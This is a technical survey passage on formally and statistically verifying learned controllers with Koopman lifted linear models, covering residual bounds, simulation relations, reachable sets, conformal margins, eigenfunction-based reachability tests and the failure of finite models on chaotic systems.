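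Each step of the proof applies the residual bound to a state known only to lie in X, so the bound must hold on all of X. In their theorem, Wang and colleagues assume the bound only on the largest invariant set inside X. This is not enough, because a state outside that set could pass the test and leave X at the next step.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the temperatures of two rooms under feedback control. Their 12 observables were the two current temperatures and the two temperatures at each of the next five steps. Only the last two observables have a residual, because the next value of each of the others is already on the list. They accepted a model once its largest residual at about 13,000 grid points was below 0.01 degrees, but the residual could be larger between those points. They also give a formula that bounds the residual between points, using a limit on how fast the dynamics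 can change. With the limit they report for this system, a rough calculation gives a margin of about 3 degrees, hundreds of times larger than the sampled error.

### Simulation between lifted systems

Aspeel and Ozay put these ideas into a general theory. Their lifted system has a lifting ψ, a rule f that gives the set of possible next lifted states, and an output map g that recovers x exactly from ψ(x). The real system is the special case in which ψ(x) = x.

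Let Y be a detailed system and Z a simpler one with the same actions. Z simulates Y if there is a refinement map ρ, which assigns to each state z of Z a set of corresponding states of Y, and which satisfies four conditions:

1. For every x in the domain, ψ_Y(x) ∈ ρ(ψ_Z(x)). The two systems start in corresponding states.
2. f_Y(ρ(z), u) ⊆ ρ(f_Z(z, u)). Wherever Y can go from a state corresponding to z, Z can go to a corresponding state under the same action.
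3. g_Y(y) = g_Z(z) for every y in ρ(z). Corresponding states have the same output x.
4. If Y has no next state from some y in ρ(z) under action u, then Z has none from z under u.

Conditions 2 and 4 must hold for every action, and for every z whose output lies in the domain.

It follows by induction over time that Z can produce every sequence of states and actions that Y can. Fixing a policy keeps only the sequences in which each action is the one the policy would choose. The same restriction applies to both systems, so Y's remaining sequences are still a subset of Z's. Therefore, if Z meets a specification under some policy, Y meets it under the same policy.

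The policy can be any function of the states so far, including a neural network, so a single check of the environment covers every agent whose actions stay in the allowed range. (Verifying Z under a particular network is still a nonlinear problem, as the first section explained.)

Aspeel and Ozay's definition also accounts for the domain by ending a sequence as soon as its next state might fall outside it, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In the example with the push, the sequence from x = 1 ends immediately, so a specification that requires the system to keep running would correctly fail there.

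When Y is the real system, we can take ρ to be the inverse of the lifting, so that ρ(z) contains the state x if ψ(x) = z and is otherwise empty. Conditions 1 and 3 then hold automatically. Condition 4 holds if the real system always has a next state. For a lifted model with a linear rule, condition 2 becomes

ψ(f(x, u)) ∈ Aψ(x) + Bu ⊕ W for every x and u in the domain

Several earlier concepts are special cases of the requirement that W contain every residual. One is the Koopman over-approximation, which is what *Koopman-inspired Implicit Backward Reachable Sets for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Balim, Aspeel and colleagues, 2023) calls a model that meets the requirement. Another is hybridization, an older technique that divides the state space into regions and uses a different linear model in each.

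| Concept | Observables | Actions in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman over-approximation | Chosen by the user | Yes |
| Approximate immersion | Chosen by the user | No |
| Hybridization | The state itself, with one model per region | Yes |

The simulation relation is broader than all three. It allows other refinement maps, which may work where the inverse of the lifting fails, and it can relate two lifted models. It is also transitive, so an engineer can simplify a large model in stages without losing the guarantee.

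### Finding a valid W

If the equations are known, computing W is a problem of bounding functions. In the worked example, the upper limit on w is valid if

0.11 − 0.1x³ − 0.01x⁴ ≥ 0 whenever −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

Aspeel and Ozay's optimization program can prove such inequalities by writing the left-hand side using sums of squares and other terms that cannot be negative on the domain. It can also choose A, B and the size of W together, but the user must first fix the directions of W's faces. If the program finds no solution, the inequality may still be true.

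The method requires polynomial dynamics, polynomial observables, and a domain defined by polynomial inequalities. If the model includes the actions explicitly, its dynamics are those of the environment alone, so the agent's network doesn't affect whether they are polynomial. But the equations of a robot arm contain sines and cosines of its joint angles, so they aren't polynomial unless they are reformulated.

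Comparing two lifted models is harder because the optimization is no longer convex. Aspeel and Ozay compared three models of a Duffing oscillator, with two, three and four observables, over positions from −2 to 2. Their test could not establish that any of the models simulated another. It succeeded for some pairs only after they enlarged the residual sets by 10 in every direction, far more than the width of the domain.

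*Model-Based Koopman-Galerkin Lifting for Guaranteed H-Infinity Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) also starts from known equations. It designs the controller using residual bounds over a stated operating region, rather than checking a finished controller afterwards.

Without equations, W has to come from data. Balim and colleagues take the largest residual in the data, measured from a well-chosen center, and add a margin for the gaps:

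radius of W = largest recorded deviation + L × b

Here b is the fill distance of the data, now measured over states and actions together, and L is an upper bound on how fast the residual can change. In the worked example, L is 0.34. If states are recorded every 0.1 along the interval, b is 0.05 and the margin is only 0.017.

Like the smoothness constants discussed earlier, L cannot be established from finite data. In their experiments, Balim and colleagues used extreme value theory, which extrapolates statistically from the largest sampled values. For a Duffing oscillator, they used it to estimate the residual limits directly, from 200 samples. Their theorem is rigorous, but it applies to these systems only if the estimates are large enough.

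*A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) proposes using a Koopman lifting to divide a nonlinear system's states into cells. It follows representative points under the real dynamics, which limits the linear model's influence, but leaves a detailed treatment of the residual to future work.

### Which properties carry over

Every trajectory of the real system is also a trajectory of the repaired model, though the model may have others. A property that holds for all of the model's trajectories therefore holds for all real ones. For example, if no trajectory of the model hits a wall, no real trajectory does. Likewise, if every trajectory of the model meets a deadline, every real trajectory meets it too.

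A proof that some behavior exists in the model does not show that it exists in the real system. In the worked example, a real trajectory that starts at 0 stays there forever, but in the repaired model, setting w = 0.11 at every step takes x from 0 to nearly 0.03. The model therefore has a trajectory from 0 that reaches 0.02, while the real system has none. Likewise, finding a successful trajectory in the model does not prove that the agent can succeed.

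The repaired model also loses exact timing. Starting from x = 1, the real system first falls below 0.1 at the fourth step. The repaired model allows x to be anywhere between about 0.066 and 0.11 at that step, and x is not certain to be below 0.1 until the fifth. We can therefore prove that x falls below 0.1 within five steps, but not that it does so at step four.

Claims about what an agent could achieve need more care, because they combine "some action" with "every disturbance". Balim and colleagues compute backward reachable sets, which contain states from which some sequence of actions leads to a target. They accept an action at state x only if

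AΨ(x) + Bu + w lies in the lifted target set for every w in W

The real residual is one of these values of w, so the same action takes the real system to the target. Finding a suitable action for each w separately would not be enough, because the agent has to act before it knows w.

This method only accepts states inside the domain at each step, so it needs no proof that the system stays there forever. On an inverted pendulum, Balim and colleagues adapted the model to many small regions to keep W small. With sin θ as an observable, where θ is the pendulum's angle, the method used fewer regions, took 245 seconds instead of 953, and found a larger set of starting states.

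In Aspeel and Ozay's framework, the two systems must use the same action, so a policy designed on the model runs on the real system without translation. The more general alternating simulation relation allows the actions to differ. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) explains that this relation still guarantees a controller for the real system, but that implementing it has several practical drawbacks.

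A proof that a policy is optimal in the repaired model does not carry over to the real system either. If the policy's cost in the model is at most 10 for every allowed disturbance, its real cost is also at most 10. But another policy might have a higher worst-case cost in the model, because of disturbances that never happen, and a lower cost in reality.

To transfer existence claims, we need a relation that works in both directions, called a bisimulation. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves the missing direction for a class of systems if they are also incrementally stable, which roughly means that two trajectories with similar inputs end up close together. The match is approximate, with a known error. The worked example has such a match, since every trajectory of the repaired model stays within about 0.053 of the real trajectory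 from the same starting state. So if some trajectory of the model reaches 0.2, the real one reaches at least 0.147.

### Certifying a nonlinear model instead

The argument about residuals also applies to nonlinear models. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) approximates a system f with a neural network N and proves that ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε at every state in a bounded region. In that region, the real system therefore follows N(x) + d for some disturbance d of size at most ε.

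The method divides the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces f with a tangent approximation plus a proven bound on what the approximation leaves out. A network verification tool then searches for a state where the error could exceed ε. If the tool finds none, the method certifies the box. If the tool finds one, the method checks it against the real f and either records a true counterexample or splits the box and tries again.

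On ten systems with up to seven input dimensions, the method certified all the larger networks tested, each in under 100 seconds. An earlier approach based on dReal, a solver for nonlinear equations and inequalities, exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of them.

Mathiesen and colleagues also tested a Koopman autoencoder that predicts the next 50 states from a starting state. Its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method certified 99.03 percent of the starting states but found 29 violations. All 29 came from two starting states near a corner of the region, where the predictions were wrong at many time steps. The system is a continuous-time system related to the exact three-observable example in the first section, so it has an exact linear model, which training failed to find.

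This certificate covers whole trajectories. An analyst only has to check that the starting state is in the certified part of the region, and one-step errors do not build up over the 50 steps. But the method needed an exact formula for the real trajectory, which is rarely available.

A nonlinear neural network can often fit a system more closely than a linear model of manageable size, which makes the disturbance smaller. But the analyst then has to compute reachable sets for the network and cannot use powers of a matrix. With a lifted linear model, most of the difficulty is in proving the residual bound, and the later calculations are easier.

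Either kind of certificate requires a lot of computation when the system being approximated contains a large network, as an agent's closed loop does. Mathiesen and colleagues measured the computation needed by treating a network with 4.2 million parameters as the real system and certifying a much smaller network against it. The networks had only three inputs, and the tolerance was 0.6 on coordinates that ranged over 60 units. The proof took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes.

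## How well does Koopman reachability analysis work for learned systems?

An engineer can quickly compute the reachable sets of a lifted linear model over hundreds of time steps, even for robots with dozens of state coordinates. Koopman reachability methods differ mainly in how they treat the residual. Early methods left it out, while newer ones either estimate its size with a chosen probability or try to bound it for every state.

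### Moving a set with a matrix

A zonotope with center c and direction vectors g₁, …, gₚ contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with each β between −1 and 1

As before, multiplying c and the direction vectors by A moves the set one step forward. To check a requirement such as h·z ≤ d, we need the largest value of h·z over the zonotope. We can choose each β separately, so this value is

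h·c + |h·g₁| + … + |h·gₚ|

In the rotating loop from the first section, the starting square has its center at 0 and direction vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one step the vectors are (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), so x₁ is at most 1.4. This bound is exact because a corner of the rotated square lies on the x₁ axis. After two steps the vectors are (0, 0.98) and (−0.98, 0), and x₁ is at most 0.98.

With 100 observables and 100 direction vectors, one step takes about a million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a millisecond. Adding a disturbance set W makes the list of vectors longer at every step. If W is a box in 100 dimensions, the list has 40,100 vectors after 400 steps. Tools keep the list short by replacing many small vectors with a few larger ones, which makes the computed set somewhat larger.

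### Enclosing a curved starting set

The analyst has to enclose the lifted starting set before the first matrix multiplication, and this set lies on a curved surface even if the states start in a simple box. In *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization*, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021) developed the first reachability algorithm for this kind of problem.

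Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, the observables are x and x², and the matrix for some later step gives a coordinate the value x − x². That coordinate's true maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.5. A box around the lifted starting set allows x = 1 together with x² = 0, giving a maximum of 1. Cutting the starting interval into pieces of width 0.125 lowers the bound to 0.375. Getting within 0.01 of the true maximum takes 200 pieces of width 0.01, and with two state coordinates the same width would take 40,000 pieces.

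Working backward from the unsafe set can avoid much of this splitting. Suppose values of 0.8 or more are unsafe in our example. Since x² is never negative, only starting states with x ≥ 0.8 could lead there. For those states x² is at least 0.64, so x would have to be at least 1.44, which is outside the starting set. This proves the model is safe without any splitting. When the algorithm can't narrow the set of possible starting states any further, it splits the set. If that also fails, it calls dReal, the slower nonlinear solver.

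Bak and colleagues fitted models to simulations of four standard systems and compared their algorithm with Flow*, a tool that analyzes the nonlinear equations directly. They tested three positions of the unsafe set for each system.

| System | State coordinates | Observables | Flow* (seconds) | Koopman (seconds) | Largest relative model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 4 | 131 | 251–1,665 | 0.6–54 | 0.9% |
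| Biological model | 7 | 104 | 239–261 | 0.6–179 | 0.04% |
| Steam governor | 3 | 71 | 61–285 | 19–183 | 0.2% |
| Roessler system | 3 | 70 | 55–78 | 3.5–9.5 | 5.8% |

The Koopman method was faster than Flow* in 11 of the 12 cases, but its result applies only to the fitted model at separate time points, whereas Flow*'s applies to the real equations. Bak and colleagues measured the model error on simulations from the corners and center of each starting set, so the error could be larger elsewhere.

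In the Roessler test, this difference could easily change the answer. The unsafe threshold differed by only 0.025 between neighboring versions of the test, while the model's error reached 0.1 a fifth of the way through the time horizon and later rose to 0.41. Some of this error may have been in coordinates that did not matter for the requirement. Even so, a proof that the model stays just below the threshold is weak evidence that the real system stays below it.

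*Reachability of Koopman linearized systems using explicit kernel approximation and polynomial zonotope refinement* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) improved both the dictionary and the enclosure. They generate observables from a kernel, using either random Fourier features or features whose frequencies come from Gaussian quadrature, a numerical integration rule. Reweighting the features according to the data reduced their number by a factor of two to three, with similar accuracy.

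They use polynomial zonotopes for the enclosure, whose points can also depend on powers and products of the β's. In our example, x = β and x² = β² describe the curved set exactly, and the later coordinate becomes β − β². The tool still has to bound this polynomial, but it needs to split the range of β only when a check against the unsafe set is inconclusive. If the observables are cosines rather than powers, a Taylor model provides a polynomial approximation and an interval that contains its error.

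These changes make the analysis faster and tighter, but the guarantee still covers only the lifted model, as Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) point out in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*.

### From recorded runs to a probability

One way to close this gap is to make the model general enough to account for every recorded run of the real system. In *Conformant Synthesis for Koopman Operator Linearized Control Systems*, Kochdumper and Bak (2022) combine trace conformance and reachset conformance to construct Koopman models that meet this condition.

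In *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, Althoff defines a system as trace conformant to a model if all its output trajectories are also possible trajectories of the model. Reachset conformance, which Althoff checks with the reachability tool CORA, only requires each measurement to lie in the model's reachable set. Suppose a model has two trajectories, one that stays at 0 and one that stays at 1. A system that jumps from 0 to 1 is reachset conformant to this model but not trace conformant. Reachset conformance is enough to show that the system avoids a region, but not to verify properties that depend on the order of events.

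Kochdumper and Bak tested their method on measurements from an electric circuit and a robot arm, and used it to control a small autonomous racecar. Nath and colleagues object that the containment guarantee covers only the finitely many trajectories in the data.

A new run may behave differently from all the recorded ones, but we can bound the probability of this if the new run comes from the same distribution as the others. We score each run by how far it departs from the model. With 100 recorded runs and one new run, each of the 101 scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the new score exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/101.

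Conformal prediction generalizes this argument. With K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the threshold is the p-th smallest score, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

For 100 runs and 99 percent coverage, 101 × 0.99 = 99.99, which rounds up to p = 100, so the threshold is the largest score. For 95 percent coverage, p is 96, so the four worst runs may exceed the threshold. With only 98 runs, 99 percent coverage would require a 99th score, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold guarantees that coverage.

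The argument holds regardless of the system's smoothness or dimension. It also holds when the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger scores and therefore a larger margin.

However, the 99 percent is an average over the calibration sets we might have drawn. If the threshold is the largest of 100 scores, there can be a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it covers less than 99 percent of future runs, and a 5 percent chance that it covers less than 97 percent. To be 95 percent sure of covering at least 99 percent of future runs, we would need 299 calibration runs.

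### Conformal reachable sets for robots

Nath and colleagues combine conformal prediction with a lifted linear model in a method called ScaRe-Kro. It is designed for robots that follow reference trajectories from a planner, and it works as follows:

1. Record trajectories from the planner and use them to train a Koopman autoencoder, with encoder E, decoder D and the linear model z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t).
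2. Encode a reference trajectory as z_ref(t), and calculate the actions that best reproduce it in the model: u_ref(t) = B†(z_ref(t+1) − A z_ref(t)).
3. Design a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared corrections. The resulting rule is u(t) = u_ref(t) − G(t)(E(x(t)) − z_ref(t)), where G(t) is a matrix.
4. Treat the encoder, all the linear steps and the decoder as one large calculation. A neural network verification tool, auto_LiRPA, then computes a box for each time step that contains every state the model predicts from the starting set.
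5. Run the controller on the real system from random starting states, and record how far each actual trajectory departs from the predicted one.
6. Use conformal prediction to turn these errors into margins, and widen the boxes accordingly.

To bound the state at any time, the tool has to handle only two nonlinear functions, the encoder and the decoder. If the dynamics and the controller were both nonlinear, a conventional analysis would have to handle two at each step, or 2T over T steps.

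The score in the last step must combine errors in different units, such as meters and radians per second. A separate set of runs gives the largest error seen for each coordinate at each time step. The score of a calibration run is the largest ratio of its errors to these corresponding values. If the conformal threshold is 1.2, every margin is 1.2 times the corresponding largest error from the separate runs. Because each calibration run has a single score, the guarantee covers all coordinates and time steps at once.

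Nath and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, including a hopper (a one-legged jumping robot) and a swimmer (a chain of links). They used 100 calibration runs for each robot.

| Robot | State coordinates | Steps | Target coverage | Observed coverage | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.40 s |
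| 3D quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.68 s |
| Hopper | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 11.0 s |
| Swimmer | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21.4 s |

The times do not include training the autoencoder. Computing the model's reachable sets took less than 0.6 seconds in every case, and the conformal step took almost all the time for the hopper and the swimmer. The learned dictionaries were small, with 10 observables for the unicycle, 24 for the quadcopters and the hopper, and 38 for the swimmer.

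The observed coverage is higher than the target partly because the sets have two sources of slack. The boxes already include the predictions for all starting states, and the conformal margin is then added on every side. A conformal method without the reachable sets had less slack, and its coverage could fall up to five percentage points below the target even with 1,000 calibration runs. The hopper's velocity margins have to be particularly wide when its foot hits the ground.

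An engineer can calibrate the margins for one reference trajectory or calibrate one set for all references from the same planner. Shared margins save time when the robot gets a new task, but they must also cover the references that the model predicts worst. If the volumes are reported as natural logarithms, sharing margins made the reachable sets of the hopper, the swimmer and the 3D quadcopter between 1.3 and 1.9 times wider per coordinate on average. The unicycle's sets became 2.6 times wider, and the planar quadcopter's about 15 times.

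### What ScaRe-Kro certifies about the agent

In the hopper and swimmer experiments, an agent trained with PPO only plans the reference trajectories, and the LQR controller chooses the actions. The certified loop therefore consists of the robot, the encoder and the LQR controller. The guarantee would not apply if the PPO agent controlled the robot directly, even if the robot followed nearly the same path.

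The guarantee also applies to random draws, not to each individual state. For margins calibrated on one reference, the probability is over starting states drawn uniformly from a small box around the start of that reference. For shared margins, it is also over the random choice of reference. Because the system is deterministic, the same one percent of starting states could leave the computed set every time, and an adversary who could choose the starting state could pick one of them.

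Using the computed sets to select references weakens the guarantee further. Suppose an engineer computes sets with shared margins for many references, discards those whose sets touch an obstacle and uses the remaining half. If runs leave their sets one percent of the time overall, all of these failures could come from the references the engineer kept, giving those a failure rate as high as two percent.

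A run can leave its set without colliding, since the set may be far from any obstacle. But if each run independently has a one percent chance of leaving its set, the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is about 63 percent.

The calibration runs must also come from the system that will be used. In these experiments, the "real" system was a simulator. A physical robot would need its own calibration runs with the same controller, and those runs would go out of date if the robot carried a heavier load or its motors wore out.

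### Trying to cover every state

Naderi and colleagues aim for sets that contain the real trajectory in every case. They do not consider conformal methods formal, because those methods give statistical guarantees. From each recorded state, they run the lifted model forward and record its error after each step. They use the smallest box containing all the errors at a given step as that step's residual set.

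The method adds a further margin for states between the recorded ones. This margin depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the real dynamics and on the covering radius δ, which is the fill distance measured over states and actions together. The method adds another set to account for bounded noise. Because the models can include products of states and actions, it also linearizes the lifted model at each step and bounds the resulting error.

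Their theorem assumes that the margin for gaps in the data is large enough, but their formula for it does not ensure this. The proof shows that two next states can differ by Lδ, while the margin extends only Lδ/2 in each direction. The margin is too small, for example, for the system x(t+1) = x(t) with starting states between −0.1 and 0.1 and a single recorded state at 0. With x as the only observable, the pseudoinverse gives A = 0, so the model predicts 0 everywhere and its error on the recorded data is 0. Here L = 1 and δ = 0.1, so the computed set runs from −0.05 to 0.05, but the real states range from −0.1 to 0.1.

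Doubling the margin fixes this example but not the general case. After k steps, two trajectories that started δ apart can be Lᵏδ apart, but the margin in the algorithm does not grow with k. With L = 1.1, the distance could be 6.7δ after 20 steps.

Naderi and colleagues tested their method on two simulated two-dimensional systems, one of them a chemical reactor, and on a small physical car called a JetRacer. Their plots show narrower reachable sets than those of an earlier data-driven method, especially over many steps. In the two simulations, their sets were also narrower than those CORA computed from the equations. For the reactor, their sets contained the states found in random simulations. This is useful evidence, but random simulations can miss the extreme states that matter most for a guarantee.

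The method needs bounds on the noise, on L and δ, and on how fast the observables can change. Naderi and colleagues estimate L and δ from the data. As with the other smoothness constants above, finite data cannot confirm the estimate of L, so the result would still depend on that estimate even with a corrected margin.

As with the kernel bounds, the amount of data needed grows quickly with the dimension. The JetRacer has three state coordinates and two inputs. If each of these five has a range of 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 contains about 160,000 points and has a covering radius of 0.11. For the hopper's 11 state coordinates alone, the same spacing would require about 285 billion points. The real states may occupy only a small part of this space, but someone would have to prove that before using a smaller grid. Conformal prediction needs only 100 runs for either system because it does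 not require data covering every state.

### Testing reachability with eigenfunctions

Safety questions often need only a yes or no answer, so computing all the reachable states may be unnecessary. *Time-to-reach Bounds for Verification of Dynamical Systems Using the Koopman Spectrum* (Ding and Deka, 2024) uses eigenfunctions to calculate when a system could get from one set to another. If no such time exists, the system cannot reach the second set from the first.

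In continuous time, an eigenfunction ψ with rate λ satisfies ψ(x(t)) = e^(λt) ψ(x(0)). Suppose λ is negative and ψ is positive on both the starting set and the target set. The travel time T must then satisfy

(1/|λ|) ln(smallest start value / largest target value) ≤ T ≤ (1/|λ|) ln(largest start value / smallest target value)

For example, let x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = −x₂, so that both coordinates are eigenfunctions with rate −1. Both coordinates start between 6 and 7. In the target set, x₁ is between 1 and 2, and x₂ is between 4 and 5. x₁ can be in its target range only between times ln 3 and ln 7, or 1.10 and 1.95, and x₂ only between times 0.18 and 0.56. These intervals don't overlap, so the system never reaches the target.

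If x₁ starts between 3 and 4, its interval is 0.41 to 1.39, which overlaps with that of x₂. The target is now reachable, but overlap alone does not prove this. For example, suppose the starting set contains only the points (2, 4) and (4, 2), and the target is the single point (1, 1). Each coordinate could take between ln 2 and ln 4 to reach 1, so the two intervals are identical. But from either starting point, one coordinate reaches 1 well before the other, so the system never passes through the target. Adding products of x₁ and x₂ does not rule the target out, because all their intervals contain T = 1.04.

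The test can therefore prove that an agent avoids an obstacle, but not that it reaches a goal. It has two advantages over propagating sets. An empty intersection rules out reaching the target at any future time, and the sets can have any shape because the method needs only the largest and smallest values of each eigenfunction. The phase of a complex eigenfunction further limits the possible travel times, and these limits repeat periodically. On a Duffing oscillator with a target in two separate pieces, Ding and Deka found two possible time windows for reaching the target, 0.8 to 1.4 and 5.0 to 5.9, and simulated trajectories agreed with both.

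Computing the time bounds took less than 0.3 seconds in every example. Finding the eigenfunctions took longer, up to 59 seconds for a system with 16 state coordinates. In most examples, the eigenfunctions were calculated from the system's known equations, which are not available for a typical trained agent.

Ding and Deka (2025), in *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty*, extend the test to eigenfunctions learned from data. They estimate the largest and smallest values of each learned eigenfunction by sampling the two sets. With a chosen probability, the ends of the time interval are then off by at most

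(sampling tolerance + largest effect of the eigenfunction error) / slowest rate

The probability in this theorem covers the sampling but not the learning. The formula uses the eigenfunction error at the worst state, which can't be calculated without the true eigenfunction. The theorem also assumes a known limit on how fast the logarithm and phase of each learned eigenfunction can change. Ding and Deka estimated this limit from samples in their experiments and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. They leave eigenvalue errors to future work.

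In tests on two systems, all 1,000 trials in each setting stayed within the theorem's bound. For a Duffing oscillator, polynomials of degree 8 sometimes gave better results than those of higher degree. Ding and Deka explain that residual DMD, which they used to learn the eigenfunctions, measures average errors, while the time bounds depend on the worst error.

In a third experiment, they tried to show that a Roessler system could not reach a certain box within one time unit. The 2025 method of Bak and colleagues, which lifted the three state coordinates to 73 observables, was inconclusive because the set it produced touched the box. The eigenfunction test gave no possible travel time, and simulations were consistent with that result. A proof would also require showing that the intervals remain separate after allowing for errors in the learned eigenfunctions.

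The method is also limited for agents that steer toward a goal. The eigenfunctions used here are zero at the equilibrium, where the agent comes to rest. If the target set contains that point, the smallest value in the formula is zero and the upper limit on the travel time becomes infinite. Ding and Deka exclude such sets.

### Compared with verifying the nonlinear loop directly

Nath and colleagues also compared ScaRe-Kro with their earlier method, which applies neural network verification tools directly to the nonlinear system, without a Koopman model. The table below gives the run times and the average width per coordinate of the direct method's sets relative to ScaRe-Kro's, so a value above 1 means that ScaRe-Kro's sets were narrower. The relative widths again assume natural logarithms.

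| Robot | Direct method | ScaRe-Kro | Relative width, margins for one reference | Relative width, shared margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 51.95 s | 0.32 s | 12 | 4.8 |
| Planar quadcopter | 59.85 s | 0.40 s | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 3D quadcopter | 2,153 s | 0.68 s | 2.9 | 1.5 |

ScaRe-Kro was about 150 to 3,200 times faster than the direct method. Its reachable sets were also narrower, except for the planar quadcopter with shared margins, where they were about nine times wider.

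Part of the difference comes from ScaRe-Kro's weaker guarantee, which allows a failure probability of one percent, whereas the direct method's guarantee is deterministic. Another baseline also uses conformal margins but predicts trajectories with an ordinary neural network, which helps separate the effect of the linear model from that of conformal prediction. On the 3D quadcopter, this baseline's sets were about four times wider per coordinate than ScaRe-Kro's. Most of ScaRe-Kro's advantage over it probably comes from the linear steps, which do not loosen the bounds as the tool propagates them.

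ScaRe-Kro also outperformed DeepReach, a learned reachability method that trains a neural network to approximate the solution of a reachability equation. The unicycle reached the goal safely in 70 percent of 250 runs with a safety filter based on DeepReach, and in all runs with ScaRe-Kro.

None of these experiments compares the methods on a trained policy that acts directly in its environment. Direct verification tools can analyze such a system if the environment's equations are known, and their results cover every starting state in a given set. One of these tools took only 2.4 seconds on the rigid-body benchmark from the first section. For small systems with known equations, there may be little reason to accept a probabilistic result from a Koopman model instead.

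The Koopman approach is more useful when the environment is a black box, as with the hopper and the swimmer. In principle, an engineer could analyze the PPO agent itself the same way, by fitting a closed-loop model to the agent's own runs, propagating the starting set through that model and calibrating the margins on at least 99 further runs. The probability guarantee would hold however complicated the policy was, but the sets might be too wide to be useful if the linear model predicted the agent poorly.

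## Why do linear models fail on chaotic systems?

A linear model fitted to an agent's runs will predict them badly over long horizons if the closed loop is chaotic. In a chaotic system, trajectories stay within a bounded region, but nearby ones separate exponentially fast. Part of the prediction error affects every kind of model, and the rest is specific to models built on a finite matrix.

### Sensitivity, mixing and continuous spectrum

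The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and keeps only the fractional part:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) mod 1

The points 0 and 1 count as the same state, so the states form a circle. Two starting states that differ by 0.000001 are about 0.5 apart after 19 steps, which is the maximum distance between two points on this circle.

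The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this sensitivity. A small gap between two trajectories grows roughly like e^(λt), and for the doubling map λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is better treated as a unit of time than as a prediction horizon, because the usable horizon also depends on how accurately we know the starting state. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless, but for the doubling map it is only 1.4 steps, and an initial accuracy of 0.000001 gives useful predictions for more than ten steps. Measuring the state a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten more, however good the model is.

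Many chaotic systems are mixing, meaning that an observable's later values become uncorrelated with its starting value. Suppose we know only that x starts between 0 and 0.1. After a few steps, the possible states are spread almost evenly around the circle, and knowing the starting range no longer helps us predict an observable's average.

A finite matrix cannot reproduce mixing. Its forecasts are sums of terms that grow, shrink or rotate like λⁿ, where λ is now an eigenvalue. Once a mixing system has settled into its long-run behavior, each non-constant observable loses its correlation with its starting value, while its root-mean-square size stays the same from step to step. Eigenvalues inside the unit circle remove the correlation but shrink the forecast to zero, and eigenvalues on the circle preserve its size but keep bringing it back close to its starting value, which restores the correlation.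 Constants are therefore the only observables that form a finite-dimensional invariant subspace.

A mixing system has a continuous spectrum instead of separate eigenvalues. If we break a recording of a steady oscillation into frequencies, we get sharp peaks, but a recording of a mixing system has its energy spread over a continuous range of frequencies, however long we record. Colbrook and Townsend point out that replacing the Koopman operator with a finite matrix destroys the continuous spectrum, since a matrix has only eigenvalues.

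### The doubling map with frequencies up to 8

Suppose the dictionary of observables consists of the waves ψₖ(x) = e^(2πikx), with whole-number frequencies k from −8 to 8. The map doubles x, which doubles the frequency of each wave, so the Koopman operator turns ψₖ into ψ₂ₖ. Applying it repeatedly takes frequency 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, which is outside the dictionary.

As with the cat map, EDMD with unlimited data then predicts zero for the next value of the last wave in the chain, ψ₈. Starting from x = 0.1, the forecast for cos(2πx) is exact for three steps and zero from then on:

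| Step | x | True cos(2πx) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0 |

The root-mean-square size of the true observable stays at 0.71 forever. Doubling the highest frequency in the dictionary extends the exact forecast by only one step, so forecasting 20 steps exactly would need frequencies up to about a million.

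The fitted 17-by-17 matrix has the eigenvalue 1 once, for the constant function, and the eigenvalue 0 sixteen times. Colbrook and colleagues, in their work on adversarial dynamical systems, use this map to show how much EDMD can miss, because the true spectrum fills the unit disc. That spectrum includes 0 because the operator has no inverse. The next value of any observable is the same at x and x + 0.5, so a function that differs at those two points, such as cos(2πx), cannot be the next value of any observable. But 0 is an eigenvalue only of the matrix, because no nonzero observable comes close to vanishing after one step.

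Residual DMD detects the problem, as it did for the cat map. The relative residual is 1 for ψ₈ and for every other eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.

Approximate eigenfunctions exist only for λ on the unit circle, and this dictionary represents them poorly. Except at λ = 1, the best combination of its waves has a residual of 0.62. Getting the residual below 0.1 takes 31 frequencies, the powers of two from 1 to 2³⁰. A dictionary could contain only those, but one with every frequency in that range would have about two billion observables.

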